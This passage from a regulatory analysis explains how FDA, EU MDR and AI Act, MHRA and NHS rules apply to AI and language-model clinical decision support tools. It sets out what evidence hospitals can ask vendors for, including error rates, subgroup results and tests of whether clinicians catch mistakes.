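| Not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors | Using a blood pressure taken at a clinic visit | Using hourly oxygen readings to spot a patient who is getting worse |
| Work with medical information | Using symptoms, discharge summaries and guidelines | Using genetic data with no established relevance to the diagnosis |
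| Support or provide recommendations to a health professional | Giving a doctor a list of treatment options | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient |
| Let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendation | Showing the sources, with time to read them | Raising an alarm for a possible stroke |

The FDA applies these criteria to each function of a product separately, and a small change in the input can change the result. A tool that drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings can avoid regulation, but the FDA will regulate it as a device if it reads the image itself. Many language models now accept images, so a hospital should ask whether the vendor intends doctors to upload scans and heart tracings or only to describe them.

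### What changed in January 2026

The FDA has long read "recommendations" to mean options. It considered software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment to be directing the doctor, so such software failed the third criterion in the table. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the agency's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions that were not in the law.

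On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it reissued with updates on 29 January. Software that gives only one specific recommendation still fails the criterion. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

Lawyers call this enforcement discretion. It is weaker than an exemption because the software is still legally a device and the FDA has only chosen not to act. The agency could withdraw this policy by itself, while Congress would have to change the law to remove the exemption. The FDA introduced the policy without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

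### Two patients with back pain

Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into two groups, those who should continue with exercise and painkillers and those who should see a spine surgeon. The software uses the patient's history, how long the pain has lasted and the findings in the chart. It doesn't analyse images, it uses ordinary medical information, and the doctor has days to read the guideline behind its advice. Because it recommends only one course of action, it fails the recommendations criterion. But if that course is the only appropriate one, the FDA, which uses almost exactly this example, doesn't intend to enforce device rules.

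Suppose the same software advises on the man with new, severe back pain who can no longer pass urine. It correctly recommends an emergency scan, the only appropriate option. The policy still doesn't cover it, because the doctor has to act too quickly to review the basis for the advice. The FDA says that software recommending care for acute back pain in an emergency is a device that it will continue to regulate.

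The urgent care assistant in the invented audit is harder to classify. It proposes a plan for any problem a patient brings in, which will sometimes be a heart attack. Under the FDA's reasoning, proposing plans for such emergencies is probably a device function. The vendor could say that the assistant is only for problems that can wait, but the hospital would then have to check whether its doctors keep to that limit.

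### When only one option is appropriate

The FDA also gives the example of a tool that recommends one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. For an uncomplicated bladder infection, nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim and fosfomycin can all be reasonable. A tool that names only nitrofurantoin in that case is outside the policy and should list all three. If a urine culture shows that the other two won't work, naming one drug may be right.

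The same product may therefore need to list several diagnoses for one patient and give only one for the next. The FDA accepts this in principle, and one of its examples is software that offers several possible diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are highly improbable. But National Law Review points out that the guidance doesn't explain how the agency will judge whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. In practice the developer makes that judgment first, usually without submitting anything to the FDA, although it can ask the agency for a view.

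Auditors can check the developer's judgment against their reference standard by counting how often the tool gave only one option when the specialists had accepted several. If this happens often, the hospital has good reason to question the vendor's claim that the policy covers the tool.

### Decisions that can't wait

The FDA says it treats urgent decisions differently because of automation bias. It holds that people rely more on software when they have no time to consider other information. That is plausible, but the pathology experiment described earlier gives it only mixed support.

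A decision counts as urgent if the clinician doesn't have time to consider the reasons for the advice, and no fixed number of hours sets that limit. Software that estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack can fall under the new policy, but software that predicts one in the next 24 hours can't. Agency staff added that some 24-hour predictions may still leave enough time for review, and that use in intensive care doesn't by itself make software a device.

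The tools that could help a hospital most in an emergency are therefore the most likely to need FDA review. A sepsis alarm is a device, and so is software that combines the reported result of a heart tracing with blood results to identify a possible heart attack, even though it doesn't analyze the tracing itself.

### Tools for patients

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA dropped an earlier plan to be lenient with some decision support for patients and their carers, according to Arnold & Porter (2022). The 2026 guidance leaves software for patients under the agency's other digital health policies, some of which are lenient towards low-risk products.

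General chatbots are mostly outside this system. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA doesn't currently oversee commercial chatbots. The likely reason is that regulation depends on intended use, and a company can say its chatbot isn't meant to diagnose or treat disease even if millions of people use it for that. A general chatbot may therefore answer a question about insulin doses without any review, although an app that calculates those doses is a device. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

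This gives the least protection to patients at home, who need it most because they may inject a wrong dose before any clinician sees it.

### Whether a doctor can review a language model's reasons

Supporters of the January policy, such as the law firm Frier Levitt, argue that it frees developers from adding artificial choices. If a patient's infection will respond to only one drug, naming that drug is better than listing three. The study by Spitzer and colleagues gives this argument some support. Radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it came in a ranked list, so listing alternatives may never have protected patients much.

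Critics worry more about the independent-review criterion, because they doubt that a clinician can review the basis for a language model's advice at all. The FDA says software built on a language model may qualify if it "can sufficiently enable" such a review. The agency recommends that developers describe their sources in plain language and put the information most relevant to the decision first.

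The disagreement is partly about the word "basis", which could mean the evidence for the advice, such as a guideline, or the process by which the model produced it. A doctor can check the evidence by opening the guideline but can't see the process, even if the model offers an explanation. The law seems to require only the evidence. That is reasonable up to a point, since doctors also take advice from colleagues whose thinking they can't inspect.

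But people who review the evidence still miss many errors, as the study by Chanda and colleagues showed. Reviewing the evidence helps even less with omissions, as in the case of the swollen knee. A tool can therefore meet the criterion as written while its most common serious errors go unnoticed.

The FDA doesn't recommend specific usability tests for showing that clinicians can review the advice, though it may ask a developer for such tests if it has doubts. A hospital can run its own by planting errors in some plans and counting how many its doctors catch in the time they normally have. If they catch few, the hospital shouldn't count their review as a safeguard, whatever the tool's legal status.

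### The evidence the FDA wants for a device

Most makers of AI devices seek clearance by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Novel and high-risk products go through other routes, and the riskiest need the most evidence. The FDA's fullest statement of what it wants from all of them is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a 67-page draft. Its recommendations aren't binding, but they suggest useful questions to ask any vendor, including one whose tool is exempt.

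| Evidence | What the maker should show | What a hospital can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will use the tool, for which patients and decisions | Do our staff and patients match that description? |
| Independent test data | Results on cases kept apart from the training data | Which hospitals did the test cases come from? |
| Subgroup results | Performance by sex, age, race and other relevant features | How many patients were in each group? |
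| Uncertainty | The range around each result, such as a confidence interval | What is the worst performance consistent with the data? |
| Human factors | That the intended users can understand and safely use the output | Did they notice when the output was wrong? |
| Planned changes | What the maker will alter later, and how it will test the result | Which changes will you make without asking us? |
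| Monitoring | How the maker will detect a fall in performance | How soon would you tell us? |

These answers can look complete but include subgroup results that are too imprecise to be useful. Suppose a vendor reports 92% accuracy overall, but only 20 of its test patients needed an interpreter, and the tool was right about 17 of them. Its accuracy for that group is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 95%. That range is too wide to show whether the tool works well for those patients.

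The FDA's final guidance on planned changes is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the maker describes each change, explains how it will test the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission. This suits a maker that wants to retrain its own model on more cases, but it is harder to apply to a product built on another company's language model, because the maker may not know what the next version will be like.

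The draft was still unfinished in October 2026, when the FDA made completing it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year that had just begun, as Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. A year earlier, it had been on the agency's list of second-tier priorities. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Developers therefore lost one general guide to clinical evidence before the draft, its most obvious successor, was final.

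### No generative device yet

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services confirmed this to MedTech Dive after the agency published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026.

Some generative products have breakthrough designation, which gives a maker closer contact with the FDA and priority in review but doesn't permit the maker to sell the product. In late November, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced this status for software that drafts radiology reports, and stated that the FDA had neither cleared nor approved it. According to the company, only 16% of breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation.

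Harrison.ai also reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In an internal test covering 14 important findings, the drafts included on average 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Neither figure measures how often a draft described something that wasn't in the image, which a hospital would need to know before letting radiologists start their reports from one.

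The FDA also lets some companies use generative products with patients without prior authorisation while they collect data, through its TEMPO pilot. One of these companies, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

A hospital that buys a language-model adviser in late 2026 is therefore almost certainly buying a product the FDA has not authorised. That may be lawful, but the hospital should ask the vendor to explain in writing why the product has no authorisation. The vendor might claim that it is exempt, that it falls under the January policy, or that it isn't medical software at all. A vendor making either of the first two claims should be able to show how the product meets each criterion.

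### What the FDA may do next

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the August discussion paper, describes possible approaches but does not set policy. One is to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. Another is a competency-based assessment, modelled on the exams, supervision and public reporting that apply to doctors. The agency is considering this because no one could test every text a generative device might receive or produce.

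The comparison with doctors is imperfect because someone who passes a medical exam can usually still answer a question when it is reworded, whereas all the models that Bedi and colleagues tested did worse when one answer option changed. An assessment of competency would need to test models on varied versions of the same cases.

The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful tools to patients sooner, but monitoring detects rare errors slowly, and patients would be at risk in the meantime.

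Under another proposal, a model's developer could give the FDA confidential information about the model in a master file. The agency could consult the file when it reviewed devices that other companies had built on the model. Submission would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could decline.

The FDA received hundreds of comments by the October deadline, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals are lobbying for technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-part approach to risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay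 patients' access or discourage investment (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

The groups are right that only the maker can fix the model, but local tests would still be necessary if the maker were responsible. Responsibility is even harder to divide when hospitals build their own tools. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

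### Discrimination by decision support tools

The anti-discrimination rule applies even to tools that the FDA doesn't regulate. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the rule, 45 CFR 92.210, in 2024. It prohibits organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of patient care decision support tools. Nearly every hospital receives such funding. The rule defines these tools to include anything that supports clinical decisions, from a paper chart to a language model.

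Since May 2025, the rule has also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A model that takes a patient's chart as input will usually receive the patient's age and sex, so it seems to fall under this duty even if nobody designed it to use them.

The rule sets no pass mark and doesn't require matched-pair tests. Still, a hospital that ran them, found a difference and changed its prompt would have good evidence of reasonable efforts, and much more than a hospital that only asked the vendor whether the tool was fair.

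The rule's list of protected characteristics does not include income or housing, so a hospital that tests only for those characteristics could fail to notice that a tool treats homeless patients worse.

### Transparency, accreditation and state law

Federal rules for certified health records can give hospitals some of the information they need. Under 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11), which took effect for developers in 2025, a company that supplies a predictive decision support tool as part of a certified record system must let users see a description of the tool, often called a model card. The description covers topics including the tool's purpose, its training data, and how the developer tested its accuracy and fairness.

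This rule requires disclosure but doesn't require good results, and it doesn't cover a chatbot that a doctor opens in a separate browser window. It also may not last, because in December 2025 the federal health technology office proposed removing the model card requirements as part of a wider effort to deregulate. A hospital should check the current text before relying on the rule, and can ask for the same information in its contracts either way.

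In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most large US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends that hospitals set up governance, test tools for risk and bias, monitor their quality, train staff, and report safety problems confidentially. The guidance was voluntary when published, and it doesn't specify how many answers a hospital should review or what error rate is too high.

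State laws mostly concern disclosure and human review. California's AB 3030 requires health facilities and doctors' offices to label messages written by generative AI that give patients clinical information about themselves, and to explain how to reach a person. The label isn't required if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The law therefore treats that review as a safeguard, but a tired clinician may approve a fluent message that gives the wrong dose.

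Texas goes further for diagnosis. Its SB 1188 allows practitioners to use AI for that purpose if they review the records it creates, and requires them to tell patients that they use it. Like California's law, it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches. (Utah's reporting conditions for AI prescribing are more detailed, but they bind only the companies that signed agreements with the state.)

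### Measures that no rule demands

The FDA can ask the maker of a particular device for almost any test that bears on its safety. For a tool that isn't under FDA review, none of these rules requires the measures in this table.

| Audit measure | Closest US requirement or guidance | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of hallucination and omission | Model cards in certified health records | Any count of errors in the hospital's own cases |
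| Calibration and discrimination of stated confidence | Model cards, where they report accuracy | Whether the tool is less sure when it is wrong |
| Instability floor | None | How often the advice changes when nothing else does |
| Flip rate between matched patients | The anti-discrimination rule | Any particular test, sample size or limit |
| Errors that clinicians catch | The FDA's independent-review criterion | Proof that clinicians find mistakes in practice |
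| Random review of live advice | Joint Commission guidance | A minimum sample, or a result that suspends the tool |

A hospital can make most of these measures binding on a vendor through its contract. For example, it could require the vendor to supply repeated runs of the same cases and to agree that use of the tool stops after a significant rise in failures. The best time to ask for these terms is before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale.

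## What European, British and international rules require

Suppose a company wants to sell general practitioners (GPs) a tool that reads their notes and lists up to five possible diagnoses. In the United States, the tool might be exempt from medical device regulation if it showed its sources and doctors had time to read them. The European Union has no such exemption, so the company would need an independent assessment before selling the tool there. In Great Britain, the company might be able to self-certify the tool.

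### How the EU classifies advice software

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, predicting, preventing or treating disease. This generally includes software that gives advice about a particular patient, but not software that only searches a library of guidelines. As in the US, the maker's stated purpose matters, so general chatbots can fall outside the regulation.

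Rule 11 of the MDR sets the risk class by the harm that a decision based on the software could cause.

| Possible effect of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Any lesser effect of a decision about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

Some of the GP tool's patients will have meningitis or a heart attack, so a literal reading of the rule puts the tool in class III. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group is more lenient, because the class also depends on how far the software determines the decision. Software that diagnoses a critical condition is in class III, but software that only helps a doctor diagnose one can be in class IIb. The company would probably argue for IIb. In either class, a notified body (an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for this work) must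 assess the tool before it goes on sale.

### Clinical evaluation

The maker has to support its claims with a clinical evaluation. The Coordination Group's guidance divides this into three parts, which for the GP tool would be:

- evidence that the symptoms and findings it uses are linked to the diagnoses it suggests
- tests showing that it reads the notes correctly and produces its lists reliably
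- results from the intended patients showing that the lists are clinically useful

Class III devices normally also need a clinical investigation, which is a study of the device in people, though there are exceptions.

The MDR requires the maker to specify and justify how much clinical evidence is enough, rather than setting a fixed threshold, and the notified body reviews that justification. This flexibility is sensible for a law that covers both hip implants and software, but it lets makers choose measures that make their products look good. Suppose the GP tool lists the right diagnosis for 920 of 1,000 patients, but for only 14 of the 20 who have a dangerous condition. The company could report 92% accuracy, even though accuracy for the dangerous conditions would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%.

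The MDR also requires software to be designed for repeatability and reliability. It doesn't define repeatability for a language model that may list different diagnoses when a doctor submits the same notes twice. The company could measure and report the instability floor, but no EU rule sets a limit for it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if a notified body has to assess it, so the GP tool is high-risk. The Act's requirements are closer to what an audit measures than the MDR's are.

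| Subject | What the AI Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and bias | The maker examines its data for biases that could harm health or cause discrimination | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Accuracy | The maker achieves an appropriate level and declares it, with the metrics | Which metric to use, and the pass mark |
| Robustness | The tool withstands errors and inconsistencies as well as possible | Which edits to test, and how many runs |
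| Logging | The tool automatically records events that help to trace risks | How much of each answer to keep |
| Information for users | The instructions describe known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups | How many patients each group needs |
| Human oversight | The people overseeing the tool can understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias | How many errors they have to catch |

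The Act does not specifically require calibration, so the company could declare the tool's accuracy without showing whether its confidence is any lower when its answers are wrong.

The oversight requirement is unusual because it names automation bias. But being aware of the bias may not be enough to prevent it, since planted errors misled even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. A maker that wants to show its oversight works should measure how many wrong lists GPs reject.

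Checking for bias using real patients' records requires data such as ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendments extended the legal basis for using such data to detect bias. A matched-pair test on invented patients avoids this restriction, but it can't replace a comparison of real patients.

Technical standards should eventually supply some of the missing detail, and a maker that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated that month.

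### Which AI Act rules apply in December 2026

Most of the requirements in the table above aren't yet in force. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late. The dates below come from the European Parliament timeline.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply | Effect on medical advice |
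|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions | Little direct effect on the quality of advice |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models | Model developers must give information to companies that build on their models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules | Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems listed in Annex III | Covers emergency patient triage |
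| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products | Covers the GP tool |

A maker of triage software could therefore face the high-risk rules eight months before the company with the GP tool. Under the Act's transitional provisions, a system already on the market before its date generally has to comply only once its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline in 2030. A tool that a hospital buys in early 2028 may therefore not meet the high-risk requirements that August.

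The postponement doesn't affect the MDR, which applies in full to new devices. Once the AI Act's rules take effect, makers will have to satisfy both laws. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) expects this to disappoint some of them. The overlap may change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device regulations the main regime for medical AI and writing the AI-specific requirements into them, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*. Companies planning for 2028 can't yet be sure which law will contain those requirements.

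### What a European hospital has to do

A hospital should use the tool only for the purpose its maker states. A hospital that adapts a general chatbot to suggest diagnoses may take on a manufacturer's duties. The MDR relaxes some requirements for hospitals that make devices for their own patients, but they must document how they designed and tested the device and explain why no equivalent product on the market would meet their patients' needs.

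The AI Act's duties for hospitals are among those that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists as postponed. When they apply, a hospital using a high-risk system will have to:

- follow the maker's instructions
- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the tool, and suspend it and notify the maker and the authorities if it may present a risk
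- report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months

Public hospitals that use AI for emergency triage will also have to assess its effect on people's fundamental rights.

None of this requires the hospital to grade a sample of answers. The hospital could meet its duty to monitor by collecting incident reports, which miss most omissions. Six months of logs may also be too short, since a missed cancer can take longer than that to be discovered.

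### Device law in Great Britain

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Great Britain still uses rules from 2002, based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced, while Northern Ireland follows the MDR. Under the 2002 rules, diagnostic software is in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". Otherwise it may be in class I, where the maker declares its own compliance without outside review. The company could argue that a list of five possibilities leaves the diagnosis to the GP. If that argument succeeded, a tool in class IIb or III under the MDR would be in class I in Great Britain.

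The wording of a company's claims shouldn't settle whether its product is a medical device. In workshops for the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), participants first treated disclaimers as important evidence, but when they saw concrete examples, they relied much more on what the product did and how people used it. Expert advisers to the programme also pointed out that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a class I device when it enters the market.

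The company can also sell in Great Britain with its EU approval. The government consulted in early 2026 on accepting EU-approved devices indefinitely, according to its guidance *Timelines for acceptance of CE marked medical devices in Great Britain (GB)* (2026). Using the EU approval would give British GPs a tool that a notified body had assessed, but the company has little reason to use it if it can enter the market through class I.

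A planned reform may not close this gap. In May 2026, the MHRA published draft regulations on classification, software and other subjects, and Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform* expected the UK to adopt them late in the year. HSJ (2026), a health service trade journal, reported concerns that the draft would put a chatbot for treating severe mental illness in the same category as a walking stick and let the company certify it itself. The draft would also give devices authorised in the US, Canada or Australia an easier route to the British market, but a company whose tool is exempt in the US would have no FDA authorisation to rely on.

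Since 16 June 2025, makers have had stronger duties to monitor both British- and EU-marked devices after sale, according to HTN's *MHRA issues call for evidence on regulation of AI in healthcare* (2025). The MHRA report acknowledges that these rules assume changes in performance are distinct and detectable, and that it is still unclear what makers of AI should monitor and how often.

### The AI Airlock

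The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA works with companies to see how device rules apply to real AI products. Its second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, accepted seven products from 51 applications. The most relevant to medical advice was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and writes the notes. About 39% of real-world notes contained output outside the product's intended purpose without active controls, compared with 20% with them.

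A note-taking tool that starts suggesting diagnoses is doing the GP tool's job without the GP tool's evidence. The figures should be read with caution because the companies ran their own case studies. According to the report, a control meant to stop users manipulating the model had no significant effect in real use because users weren't trying to manipulate it. Another control presumably produced the improvement, but the report doesn't explain which, and even the lower figure is still one note in five.

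TORTUS also had a precision of 0.989 in real use. If this is the share of its statements that were right, about one in 90 was wrong, and omissions from the notes aren't counted. Workshop participants warned that such reliability could lead doctors to check less carefully. They suggested tracking how long doctors spend on each review and how much they edit, as indirect signs of attention.

The MHRA also concluded that limits for acceptable performance should reflect clinical importance as well as statistics. Suppose the GP tool's accuracy fell from 92% to 91.5% between two batches of 100,000 consultations. The change would be statistically significant but might not matter much. If missed heart attacks rose from one in 20 to three in 20, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the company should still investigate each missed case.

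### The National Commission's recommendations

On 10 September 2026, an independent commission set up by the MHRA published 44 recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Under one proposal, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates, new models would enter use under close supervision and get fuller authorisation after showing that they work safely. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a way for the public to search for a device's safety information, and stronger enforcement powers.

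HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission was particularly concerned about class I medical devices, because many AI products enter the market in this class and regulators know little about their risks and benefits. The commission suggests that some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before use. It also wants contracts to state which risk controls the maker and the healthcare provider are each responsible for, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden.

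MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. Acceptance doesn't change the law. The MHRA has promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 and a consultation on classification in 2027, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). A third phase of the Airlock will test ways to monitor devices in use. Until new classification rules take effect, the company can still argue for class I.

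### What NHS organisations have to do

National Health Service (NHS) standards partly make up for weak device rules because they also apply to health software that isn't a medical device. In England, DCB0129 requires the software's maker to manage clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys it. A practice or hospital adopting the GP tool would need a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer, a log of possible hazards, and a written case that the remaining risks are acceptable. Buyers also use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, which cover clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use.

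These standards require the right people to consider hazards before launch, but they don't specify an error rate. One entry in the hazard log might be "the tool leaves out a dangerous diagnosis". The safety officer could rate that hazard as unlikely from opinion alone, or could grade the tool on 200 local cases and count how often it happens. Only the count would give the practice a figure to compare with results after an update.

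The standards matter most for software that device law doesn't cover. According to HTN, MHRA guidance says that some products meant only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review aren't devices. The commission has recommended tools to help providers judge whether they are ready for AI, but providers will need to do their own testing in the meantime.

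### Guidance that binds nobody

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in January 2024 on large multimodal models, which can take in more than one kind of input, such as text and images. The WHO makes more than 40 recommendations to governments, developers and healthcare providers, and warns about false or incomplete answers and automation bias. Its most demanding recommendation is that governments require independent audits of widely used models after release, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. This would better protect patients who use general chatbots, but governments don't have to follow it.

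In 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten joint principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, makers should use data that represents the intended patients, keep training and test data separate, test under clinically relevant conditions, and monitor models in use. The regulators also emphasise how well the clinician and the AI perform together. For the GP tool, that means measuring whether GPs make better diagnoses with the list, including when the list is wrong. The same regulators later agreed on five principles for planned updates, set out in the MHRA's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*.

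Neither the WHO's guidance nor the joint principles bind anyone, and they set no numerical limits.

### The evidence the GP tool would need

| Market | Likely class | Who checks before sale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | IIb or III | A notified body | Clinical evaluation, plus the AI Act's evidence from August 2028 |
| Great Britain, if the tool only supports the GP's diagnosis | I | The maker | The maker's own technical file and clinical evaluation |
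| Great Britain, if it allows direct diagnosis | IIa | An approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body | The same types of evidence, with independent review |

The company could prepare for all three with one study. It would sample ordinary GP consultations, have specialists set the acceptable diagnoses, and report missed emergencies separately. It would compare results by age, sex, ethnicity and language, rerun the same notes to measure how much the tool's answers vary, and test GPs with and without the tool. If the tool displays its confidence, the study should report calibration and discrimination. Much of this goes beyond what any of these rules specifically requires, but a buyer could reasonably ask for all of it.

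### What published studies should disclose

Reporting standards help buyers judge such a study. TRIPOD-LLM, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, is a checklist for research on language models in healthcare, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items. Not every item applies to every study. It asks authors to disclose details such as:

- the model's name and version, and how recent its training data is
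- the prompts, how the authors developed them, and settings such as temperature
- where the test data came from and whom it represents
- how people graded the answers, and how well the graders agreed
- how much human oversight the intended use involves

Other checklists cover studies of chatbots that give health advice (CHART), early tests of AI in clinics (DECIDE-AI) and randomised trials (CONSORT-AI).

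These checklists don't bind vendors, although a journal can require authors to complete one. They cover how fully a study describes its methods, so a paper could meet every item and still report on a dangerous tool. They are mainly useful to a hospital for spotting details missing from a company's study. If the study omits the model version or the prompt, the hospital can't rerun the test or tell whether the results apply to the product on offer. It should ask for those details before relying on the figures.
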